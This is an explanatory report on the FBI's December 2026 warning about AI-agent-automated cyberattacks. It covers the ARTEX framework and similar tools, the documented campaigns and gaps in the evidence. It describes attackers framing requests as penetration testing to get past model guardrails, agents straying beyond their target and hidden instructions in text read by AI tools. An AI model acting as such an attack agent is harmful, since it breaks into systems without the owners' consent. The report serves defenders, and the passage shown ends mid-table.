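# The FBI's December 2026 warning about AI-automated cyberattacks

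## What did the FBI announce on 5 December 2026?

On 5 December 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a public service announcement (PSA) under the heading *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (alert number I-120526-PSA). The FBI says attackers now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own next steps, to automate much of a break-in, from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. It says the campaigns have been under way since at least October 2026, with targets around the world. The notice is mainly for organizations that run applications open to the Internet, self-service portals, cloud infrastructure, or systems shared with partners and suppliers.

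The first of the main recommendations is that organizations put fewer systems within reach of the public Internet and protect those that have to stay there. They should prioritize repairing weaknesses that lead to critical systems, rather than ranking each flaw by its severity alone. Software should automatically cut off stolen logins and isolate affected machines, and staff should review the case afterwards. The keys and tokens that programs use to log in should expire quickly and give access only to what the task requires. An AI tool that reads outside text, such as emails or invoices, should need a person's approval before it pays anyone or changes a record, because attackers can hide instructions in that text. Finally, organizations should run automated attacks on their own networks to find the routes to administrator control before attackers do.

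### The basic terms

Defenders usually divide an intrusion, or unauthorized entry into a computer system, into phases. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) does the same. It is a FLASH, the FBI's format for technical alerts to network defenders, and was issued three weeks before the PSA. In the first phase, reconnaissance, the attacker works out which systems the target runs and which of them respond to connections from outside. The attacker then gains initial access, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password. Next, the attacker secures a foothold, which is a way back in if the first entrance closes, and tries to turn an ordinary account into privileged access, which is administrator-level control over a system or cloud account. With that control, the attacker can look around inside the network, move from machine to machine, collect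 data and copy it out, a step called exfiltration.

Much of the skilled work in an intrusion happens between those phases, when someone has to read one tool's output and decide what to try next. The FBI says attackers are handing this work over to software.

The software often comes from penetration testing, a legitimate trade in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Testers share many of their tools freely. ARTEX, the open-source program at the centre of both FBI documents, is one such penetration testing tool. It works the same way whether or not the owner has agreed, so a thief can use it without modifying it.

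Three more terms recur in the FBI's advice. An Internet-facing system is any system that people can reach from the public Internet, such as a customer login page or a half-forgotten supplier portal. A machine credential is a key, token or service account that software uses to log in. These credentials attract thieves because a backup script, unlike a person, can't be asked to enter a code from a phone. An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests an attack, such as an IP address (the numerical address of a machine on the Internet) or a telltale file name. It is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation.

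### Why the FBI writes "Super Intelligence"

The title of the PSA refers to ordinary AI, not to machines cleverer than any human. Its wording comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. Executive Order 14434 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

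The order has no new definition either. Giella (2026) quotes the relevant clause in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The clause uses the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, and would include a spam filter. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, therefore treats the immediate change as one of language.

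An official definition of "super intelligence" may follow. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one for Congress. The deadline passed on 28 November, a week before the PSA, and Giella was still using the borrowed definition on 6 December. Stanciuc also reports that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between the names "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

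The "super intelligence" in these attacks is a language model that almost anyone can rent. AI companies and researchers typically use "superintelligence", in one word, for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and some of them warn publicly about losing control of it. Nothing in the FBI's documents concerns that. The FBI adopted its term recently. Its Cyber Strategy of September 2026 still had an objective to "Adopt Artificial Intelligence to Scale Operations", but its FLASH of 13 November refers to "SI agents". According to the FLASH, ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models. Attackers most often used models from DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI attributes partly to their low cost.

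### From the release of ARTEX to the PSA

Less than half a year separates the tool's appearance from the FBI's warning to the public.

- July 2026: A developer who goes by the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub, and stated that it was for authorized testing.
- August: This is the earliest month to which the FBI traces malicious use of the tool.
- 8 October: After reports of abuse, the developer withdrew the repository. Copies and modified versions stayed in circulation, as did a commercial edition.
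- 21 October: Microsoft reported that a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in a compromise of the software company ConnectWise, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).
- 13 November: The FBI issued its FLASH on ARTEX, number FLASH-20261113-001.
- 30 November: The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an alert, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and emailed it to subscribers the next morning. On the same Monday the FBI opened Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organizations prepare for faster attacks. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, broke the news that day with a statement from the FBI's director, Kash Patel, and wider coverage followed on 1 December.
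- 5 December: The FBI published the PSA.

The FLASH came out on a Friday, the day after Microsoft 365 failed and the same day a ground stop delayed flights across the country for hours. When Stanton (2026) reviewed these disruptions in *What is ARTEX?* on 17 November, officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX or to any cyberattack.

Countershift foreshadowed the advice in the PSA. Three of the campaign's six themes return there almost unchanged: responding at machine speed, securing the credentials that software uses, and putting controls on AI tools. Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, presents the campaign as a sequel to the ARTEX warning. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, introduced it with a figure from the FLASH, saying that attackers had in some cases gone from picking a target to privileged access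 in under three hours. Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, also reports this remark. Otto notes that the FBI did not say how common that pace was.

### How the PSA differs from the FLASH

The FBI wrote the PSA as an update and asks readers to use it with the FLASH. The largest change is that the FBI warned about a class of programs, rather than the single program it had warned about in November. It called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" toward largely automated attacks. CISA had warned about the same class five days earlier, under the name agentic offensive frameworks. In this kind of attack software, a language model plans the steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next step. CISA named five of them: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The FBI's more dramatic wording makes it easy to miss CISA's point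 that these frameworks exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, only faster and against more organizations at once.

The list of targets changed too. In the November FLASH, the FBI named ten sectors, including financial services, government, semiconductors and the legal industry. In the PSA, it refers more loosely to several critical infrastructure sectors and singles out government and law enforcement. Law enforcement was not on the November list, as The Hacker News also observed. The FBI describes no case behind the addition, so it could reflect a single police department or dozens.

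The PSA contains new indicators, including 102 IP addresses according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The bureau also describes signs that distinguish ARTEX from other AI-driven tools. It advises defenders to check an address before blocking it, because cloud providers reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now have it. Some of the protective advice is also new, and it is meant to cover the whole class of AI-driven tools.

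The older document, the FLASH, has more on actual cases, though. In it the FBI cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people, and the ConnectWise compromise. Two versions of the ConnectWise sentence are in circulation. In the FBI's PDF, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one customer organization's separate area within a shared cloud service). In the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, it led to "attempted sign-ins to" the same number. The second version is safer to rely on because it agrees with Microsoft's findings as The Hacker News reports them. In that version, the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, and the figure doesn't show how many they entered.

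### Why one document says August and the other October

The FBI wrote in the FLASH that attackers had used ARTEX "since at least August 2026", and in the PSA that they had run AI-enabled campaigns "since at least October 2026". If both are read as start dates, they conflict, because ARTEX is one of the AI-enabled tools, and attackers can't have started using such tools later than they started using ARTEX.

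The FBI has not explained why the dates differ, but they most likely refer to different sets of attacks. August is the earliest known misuse of ARTEX across all the groups and sectors in the FLASH. The campaigns that prompted the update, which targeted government and law enforcement among others, seem to have begun in October. The FBI describes its IP addresses as infrastructure that investigators observed within a specific "activity window", which fits this reading. Both sentences also include the words "at least", which leaves room for earlier cases.

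AI-automated attacks began before either month. The Hacker News covered attackers' misuse of HexStrike, another of CISA's five frameworks, in September 2025. News reports can blur the distinction between the August and December statements. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes both sentences and credits both to the FBI's "announcement", though the August one comes from the FLASH.

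### What the FBI left out

The PSA is a broad warning with few facts about the attacks themselves. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were or estimate how often the attackers got in. Skinner notes that it did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and that it announced no arrests or charges. The bureau also blamed no country, as CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* points out, although six weeks earlier Microsoft had publicly tied one ARTEX campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state.

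CISA's alert only partly fills the gap. The agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in the United States at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. This is firmer than anything in the PSA because it describes a US agency responding to actual incidents. But as The Hacker News points out, CISA gave no count more precise than "numerous" and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

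The FBI may have good reasons for its silence. It leads investigations of significant cyber incidents in the United States, and investigators rarely publish details of open cases. Victims also have less reason to call if they expect to be named in a press release. The bureau has not given these or any other reasons. Someone who reads only the PSA learns that such attacks are under way and what to do about them, but can't estimate from it how likely their own organization is to face one.

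## How do the attack tools work, and what do people still do?

CISA calls the attack tools agentic offensive frameworks, a term Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had used a month earlier. By September, Google's analysts had noticed that the more advanced attackers were moving on from basic prompting, in which a person asks a chatbot for help with one job at a time. These attackers had begun to give agents whole series of jobs.

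### From a goal to an attack

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), which Cisco's security research group, Talos, published on the same day as the FBI's FLASH, describes how the ARTEX framework works. A human operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX saves the results in a shared graph that records the systems found so far, their weaknesses and the work already done.

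Most of the tools are old. Talos lists free scanners, search engines for Internet-connected devices, and services that get past CAPTCHAs, crack scrambled passwords or track leaked ones. The new part is that the model reads each tool's output and picks the next step.

Attackers used fixed scanning scripts to run tools automatically long before language models, but a script's author has to decide beforehand what it will do with each result. If a login page rejects a request because one field is missing, the script records a failure and goes on to the next address, while a model can read the error message, fill in the field and try again. If a scan finds a password in a forgotten file, the script adds the file to its report, but an agent can also try the password on the company's other systems. The FBI lists quick changes to failed requests, the use of newly discovered credentials and faster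 decisions among the common characteristics of AI-driven attacks.

Amazon recently watched an agent work this way on a decoy, a fake server that offered tools to visiting AI programs, including one that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) relays the company's account of 3 December. The agent asked for the list of tools and picked out the credentials tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. Over 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions, such as setting up a way back in and mapping storage and user accounts, without a syntax error. The episode is good evidence of the agent's speed, but because Amazon built the decoy to attract intruders, it is weak evidence of how the agent would have done against a defended network.

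Agents can also work on many targets at once. The attackers in the ConnectWise case peaked at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, though a simple script could do that too. The harder part was working out what each opened account gave access to, which a person used to have to do. The FBI says ARTEX does this for stolen cloud credentials, taking less than a second for each one.

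An agent that picks its own next step can pick the wrong target. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) aimed ARTEX at the domain of Baldur, the security firm whose blog he was writing for. ARTEX soon began looking into unrelated companies that resembled the target. He then planted a false address record that pointed to the machine running ARTEX. ARTEX found the record, treated it as part of the target and started building tools to scan itself. Straying from the target wastes an attacker's money, while a contracted tester whose agent strays onto another company's systems breaks the agreement that makes the work legal.

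### ARTEX and the models behind it

The developer wrote ARTEX in Go, a programming language common in network software. The developer had earlier written ScopeSentry, a scanning platform that finds a target's domains, addresses and open ports. TechRadar reports that Censys, a company that maps the Internet by scanning it, describes ARTEX as an "AI agent layer" on top of ScopeSentry. Several specialized agents turn the operator's plain-language goal into commands.

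ARTEX doesn't include software for controlling machines after a break-in, but operators can attach their own through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Talos found several copies of ARTEX installed alongside remote-control programs such as VShell and AdaptixC2, or GoPhish, which sends phishing emails.

An operator can also swap one language model for another. The FBI says attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models for their low cost, their balance of capabilities and their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Cost matters because the framework has to call the model repeatedly during a single attack. Guardrails are the refusals that a model's maker trains into it. A penetration testing tool presents its requests as part of a test, and the model generally can't check whether the system's owner has agreed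 to it.

The attacker who broke into South Korean banks used several models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports findings by the security firm CrowdStrike, which examined files the attacker had left exposed. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but some of those sessions ran on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6, instead of Claude.

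Model companies can close the accounts of people who abuse their products, but that only helps if the account belongs to the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in the Korean case reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal the keys to other people's AI accounts, then used those accounts to search for more keys (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

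### The other four frameworks

The remaining frameworks on CISA's list do much the same job through different interfaces. HexStrike plugs into a program the operator may already have, such as Claude Code or the code editor VS Code, and gives it security tools to run. PentAGI has its own web interface, where the operator can follow the agents on a graph of the whole attack. Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable from the Internet.

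Cairn has turned up in some of the more serious cases. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google saw Cairn and PentAGI in activity against an aerospace organization in the United States and organizations across Asia. Cyber Strike AI is open source, and The Hacker News reported on its deployment in March 2026, four months before ARTEX came out. Some operators run the two together, and Censys found at least 70 machines with both.

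Talos describes Hephaestus, a tool that isn't on CISA's list. An operator can install it on a rented server with a single script and then direct it entirely through the messaging app Telegram.

### What people still decide

Before any of these programs can attack, someone has to rent a server, install the framework, connect a model and find a way to pay for it. The Hacker News wrote on the day of the PSA that people also chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. Afterwards, someone has to make use of what the agents obtain. In the Korean case, it is unclear whether anyone had planned for this. The attacker's records contained no specific plan to make money, according to Bot Mutiny, although the FBI calls the campaign financially motivated.

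People did much less during the intrusions themselves. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) provides the best evidence, because the security company's researchers could see the operators' control panels. They found that attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to find vulnerabilities, exploit them and pursue the goal at scale, "often with very little human involvement". Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, similarly described operations that run with "minimal human intervention".

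Attack agents that need little human involvement don't necessarily get good results. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Check Point's findings include thefts of logins and of the certificates that show where software came from. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same research, gives the yield in its headline as three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If that is a fair measure, agents can work unattended for a very long time and achieve little.

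Two cases come closer to full autonomy. In July 2026, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, calls the attack "near-autonomous" and reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it.

In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, Google's analysts write that they believe Russian-speaking hackers ran the first attack with no human involved at any stage. According to Otto, the system, which Google named "exploit_agent", monitors widely used software and compares the code before and after each security fix. It infers the flaw from the difference, then writes an attack and launches it. The victim data that Google found pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

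This is hard to reconcile with the statement in The Hacker News, three weeks later, that people oversaw the runs in every documented campaign. Google's case looks like an exception, although people still played a part. Someone built the system and decided what it should look for, and one of its configuration files includes instructions on where the user should enter the keys for the AI services.

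Talos says it has seen these frameworks automate the full attack chain, but its "full" chain seems to stop soon after the break-in, because the same post expects autonomous movement from machine to machine, followed by data theft, as a later development. The FBI says ARTEX has tried to move between machines, but security software on those machines blocked the attempts the FBI describes.

"Autonomous" is therefore a fair description of the steps between the first command and the result, at least in some campaigns, but it is misleading for the campaign as a whole. The FBI uses the word in the title of the FLASH, though "largely automated", the term it uses in the PSA, fits the evidence better.

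### Do the tools make up for a lack of skill?

The FBI says in the FLASH that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible, since the software takes over the step that used to need an experienced person. Talos also thinks such tools reduce the skill attackers need. But the FBI's unqualified wording suggests more direct evidence for the claim than there is.

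CrowdStrike said the attacker in the South Korean case may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). This case seems to fit the FBI's description best, since it would mean one young man broke into several banks with a free program and a cheap model. However, CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to that suspect (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026), and it titled its own report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Even if the identification is right, the suspect's age doesn't show how well he can hack.

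The files that operators leave exposed are better evidence of their skill. Censys found 32 publicly accessible file directories on machines that ran ARTEX. One installation exposed its operator's entire home directory, including the command history. CrowdStrike discovered the Korean operation partly because the attacker had left prompts and session records where anyone could read them. These are beginners' mistakes, but at least one of the people who made them broke into banks' systems. Skilled attackers can be careless too, and researchers are bound to find the careless ones first.

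Experienced hackers have also used ARTEX. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have tied it to Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, two China-based groups covered in the next section. Experienced groups benefit from the tool because it lets them do more at once.

There is also evidence that AI helps people attempt attacks more than it helps them succeed. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used to build many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

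The FBI's claim about scale is better supported than its claim about skill. The FLASH says that small groups can now run several campaigns at once, and Check Point and Amazon both saw operators doing something close to that. None of these cases shows how often a true novice gets through a competent defence.

### Why withdrawing the code did not work

The developer took ARTEX down from GitHub on 8 October and said they planned to continue it as a closed-source product. They denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. The code had by then been public for more than two months, and removing the repository did not delete any copies other people had already downloaded.

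An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, while the original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 in its first ten weeks. The translation also had more than 6,900 forks, which are separate copies that others can change, and on 20 November people made a new one about every two minutes. Many forks are never run, so these numbers measure interest more than attacks.

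Attackers do use some of the modified versions. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds operators had made from 11 forks. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using a tool called AntiFox to search for credentials and break into Amazon cloud accounts, under a subheading about ARTEX forks "wreaking havoc".

The FBI calls the paid version ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News lists an "ARTEX-Pro" among the renamed forks, so the name may refer to more than one product.

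Use of ARTEX rose steeply after the developer withdrew it, but it would probably have risen whatever the developer did. CrowdStrike had published its report on the Korean attacks only the day before, and a large audience learned from the news coverage that the tool existed and worked. The English translation also let people who don't read Chinese use it.

### How many copies are running?

Researchers estimate the spread of ARTEX by counting its consoles, the web pages from which operators control the framework. Each operator has to host one, and many leave theirs open to the Internet, where anyone can find them by scanning. The published counts differ widely.

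| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Machines with an exposed console, early November | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Live, publicly accessible consoles, early November | 1,608 |
| Check Point | All systems identified as having hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Intezer | All consoles seen from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer | Those first seen after the withdrawal | 7,596 |
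| Intezer | Those online in the final week | about 4,200 |

In the FLASH, the FBI reports "over 1,600" exposed consoles as of early November. Greig traces the figure to Censys, but the company's own post, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, gives 1,465. Check Point's count of 1,608 is a better match. The FBI adds that the true total is probably higher because some consoles sit behind firewalls. Censys makes a similar point, so the FBI may have drawn on both Censys and Check Point.

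The much larger figure comes from the security company Intezer, whose research The Hacker News reports. Its researchers searched almost six months of stored scans for the browser-tab icon that every version of ARTEX shares. They counted every console they found, including those that had since disappeared. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, so the total for the whole period is bound to be several times the number online on any one day.

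Growth explains much of the remaining difference. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal, so a count in late November would be well above one from the start of the month. The figures still don't match. At Intezer's weekly rate, its running total would have passed 4,000 in early November, when Check Point had identified 2,557. The companies scan in different ways, and nobody has published a comparison.

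None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Intezer counted IP addresses, so a console that moves to a new server appears twice. Censys found that about 650 of the 1,465 machines it found belonged to two groups of identically configured servers, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations. Many consoles belong to researchers or to red teams, which organizations hire to attack their systems as a test. From outside, a server running a test like Joensen's can look the same as a thief's.

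Censys found that 155 of the machines, about a tenth, also ran at least one tool common in attacks. Some of these may belong to professional testers, who also use Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that was one of the tools Censys looked for. The other nine-tenths could include attackers who keep their other tools elsewhere, and none of these counts include attackers who hide the console behind a firewall.

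## What evidence supports the warning?

In the PSA, the FBI bases its description of ARTEX on "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations", but it publishes neither. Anyone checking the warning has to rely on security companies' detailed accounts of several campaigns and a few statements by other officials. Most of the figures in these sources are for organizations that attackers tried to enter, while figures for those they did enter are rarer and much smaller.

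### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

The most complete figures come from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a blog post of 21 October. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group active since 2021 that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that, from September 2026 at the latest, the group used ARTEX to attack hundreds of organizations in industries from aerospace to law. Microsoft runs the service that checks Microsoft 365 logins, so it could see both failed and successful attempts.

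In *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Greig (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". But the company also said the group gained lasting privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations". In multiple cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Microsoft did not say how many.

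The group's October attack had two stages, which later reports often merge. In the first, from 10 to 14 October, it tried password spraying, which means guessing likely passwords across many accounts. It targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations. According to Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. Failures peaked at 2,900 a minute. The group can't have sustained that rate for long, because all 151,000 attempts would have taken less than an hour.

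The attempts were also poorly targeted. Attackers who spray passwords usually make only a few guesses per account, because login services lock an account after too many. Storm-0940 sometimes did this, but it also tried selected accounts repeatedly, and 48 of them had more than 1,000 failed logins each. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response. A locked account generally rejects even the correct password, so almost all of these attempts were wasted.

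The second stage began on 15 October and needed no passwords. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and customers give it standing permission to enter their tenants. The attackers had obtained the service's machine credentials, so they could sign in as the backup software. They tried this at more than 2,250 tenants.

Kapko reports that in some tenants the agents went further, exploring the user directory, changing application credentials so that they could return, and altering groups and privileged roles. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began to restore them four days later. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) notes that the attackers' access could persist even after the backup software was disconnected.

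Microsoft has not said how many customers the attackers compromised. It reported seeing them active in "multiple" customer environments (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). It also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone viewed or stole data.

One widely repeated sentence from Microsoft's post misleadingly combines two separate numbers, so that Storm-0940 seems to "reach" all 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute. The count of tenants comes from the ConnectWise stage, but the only measured peak of 2,900 in Kapko's account comes from the password spraying, which failed. The ConnectWise stage may have run just as fast, but without a separate measurement, the figure is evidence only of how quickly the agents can try to log in, not of how quickly they can break in.

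### Did the attackers enter 2,250 tenants?

Microsoft's word "reach" is easy to read as "enter". By the morning after Microsoft's report, a headline was circulating that an AI agent had "hacked" 2,250 tenants, and Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had claimed something narrower. Todd, writing on 17 November, took "reach" to mean that the attackers had access to all 2,250 tenants. The FBI used similarly strong wording, "enabled access to", in the FLASH three weeks after Microsoft's report.

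The official PDF still had this wording on 16 November, three days before JC Post published the version with "attempted sign-ins to". The FBI most likely corrected the sentence between those dates. JC Post's text otherwise follows the PDF almost word for word, and a local news site has little reason to rewrite one clause of a federal alert.

The first version is defensible if "enabled" means only that the stolen credentials could have opened those tenants, but few readers will take it that way. Attempted sign-ins prove only that an AI-driven attack can target thousands of organizations at once. If the attackers had entered every tenant, the case would also prove that such an attack can succeed at that scale. The difference also matters to a ConnectWise customer, who would have to treat "access" as a break-in but could respond to an "attempt" by first checking the logs.

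The FBI cites the same source for the 2,250 tenants and the three-hour figure, and both match the numbers Microsoft published in October, so the FLASH doesn't independently confirm them.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike was able to observe attackers more directly. Its 29 October report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), describes a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw a single ARTEX controller attack organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The controller occasionally exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts.

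The group targeted more than 200 organizations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. The Hacker News later wrote that the attackers had got far enough at these nine to plant malware. KIberblick's *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike saw only password spraying and scans for credentials at a dozen or more others. These accounts don't describe what happened at the remaining organizations, up to 180 in all, and some of those may only have been listed in a target file.

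Nine out of 200 is less than 5%, but the true share could be higher. CrowdStrike counted only what it could confirm, and it can see more on machines that run its own software. The FBI says in the FLASH that ARTEX agents had listed Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. If Vapor Panda's agents did the same, they would have preferred the machines where CrowdStrike could see least.

A few successful intrusions can be enough for espionage. Vapor Panda carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. It also went after 19 US organizations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy, though Bot Mutiny describes these only as targets. KIberblick reports CrowdStrike's view that the group's mission hasn't changed and that it probably uses ARTEX to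 gain more footholds faster.

CrowdStrike also put the agents' speed at more than 1,500 commands an hour, or 37 times the human pace, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). This implies about 40 commands an hour for a person. But the comparison overstates the software's advantage, because a skilled person who thinks before typing needs fewer commands. A high count can also reflect failed attempts, as with Storm-0940's 151,000 failed logins.

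Bot Mutiny points out that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, provides some support for the general pattern. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky both documented attacks by Chinese-linked hackers using ARTEX or Cyber Strike AI. Kaspersky's work doesn't verify CrowdStrike's count, but it makes it less likely that CrowdStrike misread its own data.

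### The South Korean financial institutions

The FBI gives the number of people affected, about 67,000, for only one of these campaigns, the South Korean attacks. CrowdStrike also concluded, in findings published on 7 October, that the attacker had copied data out, so this campaign clearly succeeded.

The attack's efficiency is harder to judge. The FBI's sentence doesn't include how many institutions the attacker tried to enter or how many lost data, so there is no success rate to compare with Vapor Panda's. The FBI cites three outside sources for the figure of 67,000 rather than presenting it as a finding of its own investigators.

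The attacks also affected countries other than South Korea. Greig reports that attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, and that the security company Zscaler found attacks on dozens of industries in several countries. These reports support the FBI's claim that the targets are spread around the world, but they add little evidence about how many attacks succeed.

### What governments have confirmed

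CISA's statement that it had responded to "numerous incidents" is the best official evidence, because CISA helped with the response and has no security product to sell. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to elaborate when reporters asked how many federal agencies were affected. Some of the incidents may not have been break-ins, but an agency seldom calls in outside help over an ordinary scan, so at least some were probably serious.

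Canadian cyber officials said they had dealt with incidents in which attackers went from selecting a target to gaining privileged cloud access in less than three hours. This may be a second source for Microsoft's figure, or it may describe the same attacks, since Storm-0940 worked across many countries and the two statements are worded almost alike.

Break-ins also appear to have risen more broadly. Greig cites a Reuters report of 30 November in which incident response firms, the companies that victims hire to deal with an intrusion, said they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These figures fit the FBI's account of the autumn, but they cover breaches of every kind, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

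### Breaches and outages at US agencies

CISA's alert came out during an unusually bad autumn for government networks. Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, at the federal courts, and at the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The public evidence connects only a few of these breaches to AI agents.

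Those connections come from a New York Times report of 4 December, which cites US officials. The officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They also thought the hackers had probably used ARTEX against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use to share warrant details and run background checks. The New York Times also reported that the Agriculture Department's networks were breached, according to Times of Oman's *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* (2026).

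| System | What happened | Public link to AI attack tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system used by the CIA | Breach of an unclassified system | Officials suspect ARTEX |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Breach | Officials think ARTEX likely |
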